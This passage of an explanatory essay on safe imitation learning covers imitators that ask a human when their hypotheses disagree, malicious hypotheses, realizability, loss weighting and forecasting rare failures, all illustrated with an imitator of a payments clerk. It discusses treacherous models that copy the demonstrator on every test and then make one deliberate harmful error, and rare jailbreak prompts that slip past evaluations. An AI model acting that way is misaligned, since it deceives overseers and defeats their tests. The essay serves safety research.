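As a modest example, suppose there are two actions, the true hypothesis has a prior weight of 1/1,000, and α is 1/100,000. The chance of ever losing the true hypothesis is then at most 1%. But the bound on the sum of cubes is about 5 × 10¹⁹, so the imitator could ask Dana about every request for thousands of trillions of years without exceeding it. Making α ten times smaller lowers the limit on the chance of loss to 0.1% but makes the bound a thousand times larger.

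Under the main theorem, an event that would be unlikely enough with the demonstrator in charge stays unlikely with the imitator, assuming the world reacts the same way whoever chose the action. The guarantee weakens as the run gets longer, and it includes the same enormous constant. With the numbers above and a year of 10,000 requests, the limit on the imitator's probability falls below 100% only for events so improbable for Dana that writing out the odds against them would take hundreds of millions of digits, so the theorem gives no useful limit for things she merely does very rarely.

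The imitator did far better than this in a small test. Cohen and colleagues simulated an employee of a luxury travel agency who chooses restaurant features for three fussy clients. The imitator considered about half a million hypotheses, with α at 10⁻¹⁴. A client would quit once the recommendations implied odds of 100 to 1 that they didn't match the client's tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client quit. About three-eighths of the steps involved a client, so it asked for help on about 4% of client requests. With equal starting weights on all the hypotheses, the theorem's limit for this case is about 10⁵⁰.

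The bound can evidently be extremely loose. But the test is weak evidence of how the imitator would do with a real person, because the simulated employee was one of the hypotheses and consisted of 12 numbers, each with three possible values.

### How many questions it takes to expose bad hypotheses

The theorem has to cover even very contrived cases, such as one Christiano described in an online discussion of the paper. There are N equally likely hypotheses, only one of them correct, and N decisions that could each be catastrophic. On most decisions, a single bad hypothesis disagrees with all the others, a different one each time. On one decision, which nobody can identify beforehand, all the bad hypotheses make the same catastrophic prediction and only the correct one disagrees. The imitator can't safely ignore a single hypothesis that disagrees with the rest, so it has to query the human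 about all N decisions.

The number of questions therefore grows like 1/w. Christiano thought that w for a real person was probably smaller than 2 to the power of minus 100 trillion, which would make the method useless. Learners' errors usually grow much more slowly, with the logarithm of 1/w.

Cohen accepted the example but found it preposterous as a picture of real learning. If the imitator first has to predict a paragraph of text, at least half of the hypotheses that start out ahead of the truth will probably get it wrong. While that continues, the truth gains weight quickly, even if its prior weight was astronomically small. Afterward, the only serious rivals are hypotheses that could predict correctly but err on purpose, so their weight relative to the truth is what matters. Christiano replied that the conclusion then depended mostly on an argument outside the theorem, and that someone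 should formalize that argument. Cohen agreed, but suspected that the formal version might have to assume the conclusion.

Vanessa Kosoy sketched an algorithm that makes the dependence explicit. It handles the case of two possible actions and a person who always does the same thing in the same situation. It assumes that the true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ and that all the malicious hypotheses together have at most ε. The learner discards every hypothesis that has a prior weight below δ or has made a wrong prediction. For each action, it then adds up the prior weights of the remaining hypotheses that predict it. The learner takes an action if its total exceeds the other's by more than ε, or if no remaining hypothesis predicts the other action. Otherwise, it asks the person what to do.

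The malicious hypotheses can't tip the balance by more than ε, so an action with a bigger lead would also have won without them. Kosoy assumes that a learner without malicious hypotheses is safe, and that asking is always safe. As for the number of questions, the learner at first asks only when the two sides are nearly equal, so each answer eliminates about half of the remaining weight. When the total is down to around ε, each answer still removes at least one hypothesis with a weight of δ or more. The number of questions is therefore roughly

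log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ

If δ is one in a million, this gives:

| Total prior weight of malicious hypotheses | Approximate number of questions |
|---|---|
| One in a million | 21 |
| One in a thousand | 1,010 |
| One in ten | 100,000 |

Christiano agreed that this settles how many questions are needed when people are predictable and learners keep explicit hypotheses. For people who act partly at random, he expected the total to grow with (ε/δ)², because a malicious hypothesis could shift probabilities slightly instead of making an outright error. The case in the middle row would then need about a million questions.

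So the method looks practical if malicious hypotheses have at most a few thousand times the weight of the true one. Christiano thought there was a significant chance that the ratio is 2¹⁰⁰ or more. Kosoy suggested reducing the ratio with a different prior. It would favor short descriptions of how the world works but allow a long description of where in the world the data comes from, as long as the location is easy to compute. Malicious hypotheses would then gain little by specifying the location more briefly. Christiano found this scary, since an attacker could exploit any remaining flaw in the prior. Kosoy replied that most flaws would affect ε and δ about equally.

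### When no hypothesis is right

All of these guarantees assume realizability, and a runtime limit can make that assumption false. Cohen and colleagues suggest making the imitator computable by restricting the hypotheses to programs that run in linear time (time proportional to the length of their input), but they don't show that a person's policy is such a program.

Suppose a runtime limit excludes every program that runs long enough to carry out Dana's duplicate check. None of the remaining hypotheses can detect a duplicate invoice, so they all predict that she will pay it. Because they agree, the imitator pays without asking. Disagreement is a good warning when some hypotheses are right and others are wrong, but not when they all lack the same ability. A hard limit can therefore remove slow, rare steps from the imitator's behavior, along with the disagreement that would have revealed the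 loss.

The protection against bad hypotheses weakens too. Suppose the best available approximation of Dana starts with the same weight as a rival, but its log loss is 0.001 nats higher per observed choice. With α at 1/100,000, the approximation drops out of the leading group after about 11,500 observed choices. The true hypothesis would not drop out this way, because no rival can predict Dana better on average.

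Unlike a runtime limit, a logarithmic runtime penalty lowers the weight of a slow hypothesis without excluding it. But if the true hypothesis is 1,000 times slower than its rivals, its weight w falls by the same factor. The developer then has to lower α in proportion, which makes the bound on the number of questions about 10¹² times larger.

Cohen and colleagues say the main weaknesses of their results include the realizability assumption and the difficulty of choosing α. They think it plausible that the imitator will rarely cause a bad event if the best approximation to the demonstrator rarely causes it. That wouldn't help with the duplicate check, where the best approximation itself makes the error.

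A later paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), relies on a different assumption. It multiplies the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, so a 99.99% chance per step becomes a 37% chance over 10,000 steps. It proves that, in the worst case, a learner that asks its mentor for help less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. But if we assume the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn, both the extra risk and the rate of asking can approach zero.

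Instead of using a prior, Plaut and colleagues assume that an action the mentor takes in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. This holds for Dana only if the measure of similarity puts fraudulent requests far from honest ones, even though the two can differ by only a few digits.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, avoid modeling the person. Their agent maximizes reward. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for a very large negative reward. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain and a lot to lose from trying anything new, and it hands control to a mentor whenever the value it expects falls too low. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's own choices will never be the first to trigger an event that a sufficiently simple rule can recognize. Realizability is still necessary, but the prior has to include the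 true environment instead of the true person.

### Giving important steps more weight

Besides improving the data by asking Dana, a developer can change the score so that errors on important steps add more to it.

In Arbital's *Selective similarity metrics for imitation*, Taylor proposes scoring an imitator more heavily on the aspects of behavior that matter most. One method is to match only certain averages. If a person answers a question with a number, the imitator could predict a bell curve and draw its answer from it. This reproduces the average and spread of the person's answers but nothing else about them, so it works for a sales estimate but not for an account number, which has to be exact.

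A more ambitious version treats the person as a somewhat erratic planner, infers what the person seems to want, and runs a planner with those aims. Taylor was unsure whether such methods are safe, because an imitator that does part of a task differently from a human may do it dangerously. The planner version looks especially risky because it means deliberately building the kind of system that Krueger worried imitation might produce by accident.

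Taylor also notes that a developer can add scores together. Log loss is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a predictor gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. The sum of two proper scoring rules is also proper, so a perfect imitator still gets the best expected score if the developer adds a proper score for important features. The added score only affects which errors an imperfect imitator makes.

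The simplest change is to multiply the loss in each context x by a weight v(x) that reflects the stakes:

weighted excess loss = average over contexts x of v(x) · Σₐ p(a|x) · ln[ p(a|x) / q(a|x) ]

If requests at Dana's desk were weighted by the error costs used earlier, $50 for an ordinary request and $10,000 for a change of bank details, the bank-detail changes would make up 67% of the total weight instead of 1%. Weights can also offset a runtime penalty. The flat penalty that eliminated the duplicate check was about seven times the check's reduction in log loss, so a weight of seven on duplicates would be enough to keep the check.

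The weights have to depend on the situation, not on what Dana did in it. Dana makes a call for about one in 200 ordinary invoices. If a developer gives every phone call in the log a weight of 100 because calls are important, the imitator with the best score would make a call for about a third of those invoices.

Weighting some training examples more heavily can also lose its effect in large networks. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights affect a deep network early in training, but that the effect fades if the network can fit all of its training examples. This is probably because an example with almost no loss adds almost nothing to the total, whatever its weight. Some standard techniques for limiting overfitting restored part of the effect, but it was hard to control. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026)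 also ties the benefit to the early part of training. Weights should therefore help most when an imitator is too small or too fast to copy everything, which is also when a developer most needs to choose what it leaves out.

Someone still has to supply the weights. Invoice amounts could serve as weights, but a request to change bank details has no amount, and a mistake there can misdirect every later payment. Dana could rate the stakes herself, but then the weights would miss any danger she overlooks.

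An imitator could also learn from the consequences of its own actions. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, study learners that can't copy the expert everywhere and so must make some mistakes. They argue that such learners must interact with the environment to find out which mistakes are especially harmful. They also prove that it helps to practice in states reached by good policies the learner can carry out, as well as in the expert's states, since the learner may not be able to match the expert there. This approach suits a robot in a simulator but not a payments desk, where some of the mistakes it would learn from are irreversible.

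Christiano gave another reason to account for the stakes during learning. If a hypothesis contains beings who work out which decisions are important and target those, the learner should be able to identify those decisions too and take extra care with them. Nobody in that discussion had an algorithm that does this.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A company that can't prevent rare errors would want to know how bad they will be before deploying an imitator. Counting errors doesn't help if none occur during testing. But the imitator gives every possible action a probability, so the company can measure how close the imitator came to making an error.

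Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to predict failures across many more inputs than they test. For each test input, they measure the probability p that the model does some specified bad thing, and convert it to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

They take the ten highest scores, plot each against the logarithm of the share of inputs that exceed it, and fit a straight line. Extending the line predicts the highest score in a much larger set of inputs. If the relationship stays linear, −ln p for the worst input shrinks by the same factor each time the number of inputs grows tenfold.

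Suppose the worst of 100 test requests has a one-in-a-million chance of making the imitator pay a thief, and the worst of 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000. Then −ln p has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of two-thirds, and the forecast continues as follows:

| Number of requests | Chance of failure on the worst request |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
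| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, mainly with requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability of a harmful response to any one of 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% when they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000. It was too low, and so falsely reassuring, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

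They also found that the chance of at least one failure can be high even if no single input is likely to cause one. For a system that makes a million calls, this overall chance may matter more than the chance of failure on the riskiest call.

The method requires someone to specify the bad behavior in advance. That is easy for many errors of commission, such as revealing a password. To specify an omission, the company has to know which requests Dana would have phoned about, so it still has to ask her.

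### A kind of failure missing from the test

Jones and colleagues assume that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the real ones, but even then a small sample can lack an important kind of input. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that makes a chatbot comply with a request it should refuse. If that prompt occurs once in a hundred million, a test of a million prompts would probably not contain it, and the line through the test scores would describe only the other prompts. Ten billion uses would include it about a hundred times.

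Schwarzer and Niekum break down the forecast's error by source. Random noise in the highest test scores usually makes the forecast too high. If the true relationship is curved instead of straight, the forecast can be too high or too low. A missing kind of input makes the forecast too low, possibly by a lot.

In a test on real user prompts labeled toxic in a public collection of chats, researchers measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast probability was too low for all eleven models tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

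Their remedy is to train the model so that its worst risks are easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test and a large simulated deployment, and train the model so that the forecast from the test matches the worst scores in the deployment. A model could also achieve this match by becoming riskier on easy inputs, so the training only applies changes that would lower an input's risk. In a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for training that only reduced risk. In a simulated maze with rare traps, the factor was 14, about the same as for ordinary training for reward. The worst-case risk fell in both settings.

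This helps if the large training set includes the rare kind of input, or one similar enough for what the model learns to carry over. Schwarzer and Niekum acknowledge that if a model's scores on common inputs barely predict its scores on rare ones, no forecast based only on common inputs can work. A treacherous model is the extreme case, because if it copies Dana exactly on every test request, it scores the same as an honest imitator, however harmful its one deliberate error will be.

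Favorable results can also depend on how researchers divide their data. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that efficient estimates of harm for individual queries can predict the risk on unseen ones. The data consisted of 25 paraphrases of each of 309 queries, and a random 30% formed the test set. Almost every query therefore had some paraphrase in the test set, so the experiment can't show how well the predictions work when a whole kind of query is held out for the test.

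A company can search for rare failures instead of waiting for them. It could write test requests of a kind missing from Dana's log, such as a fraud in which the thief also controls the supplier's phone line. Jones and colleagues warn that such a search can find failures too rare ever to matter and still miss others by looking in the wrong place. Schwarzer and Niekum add that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous, even during a test.
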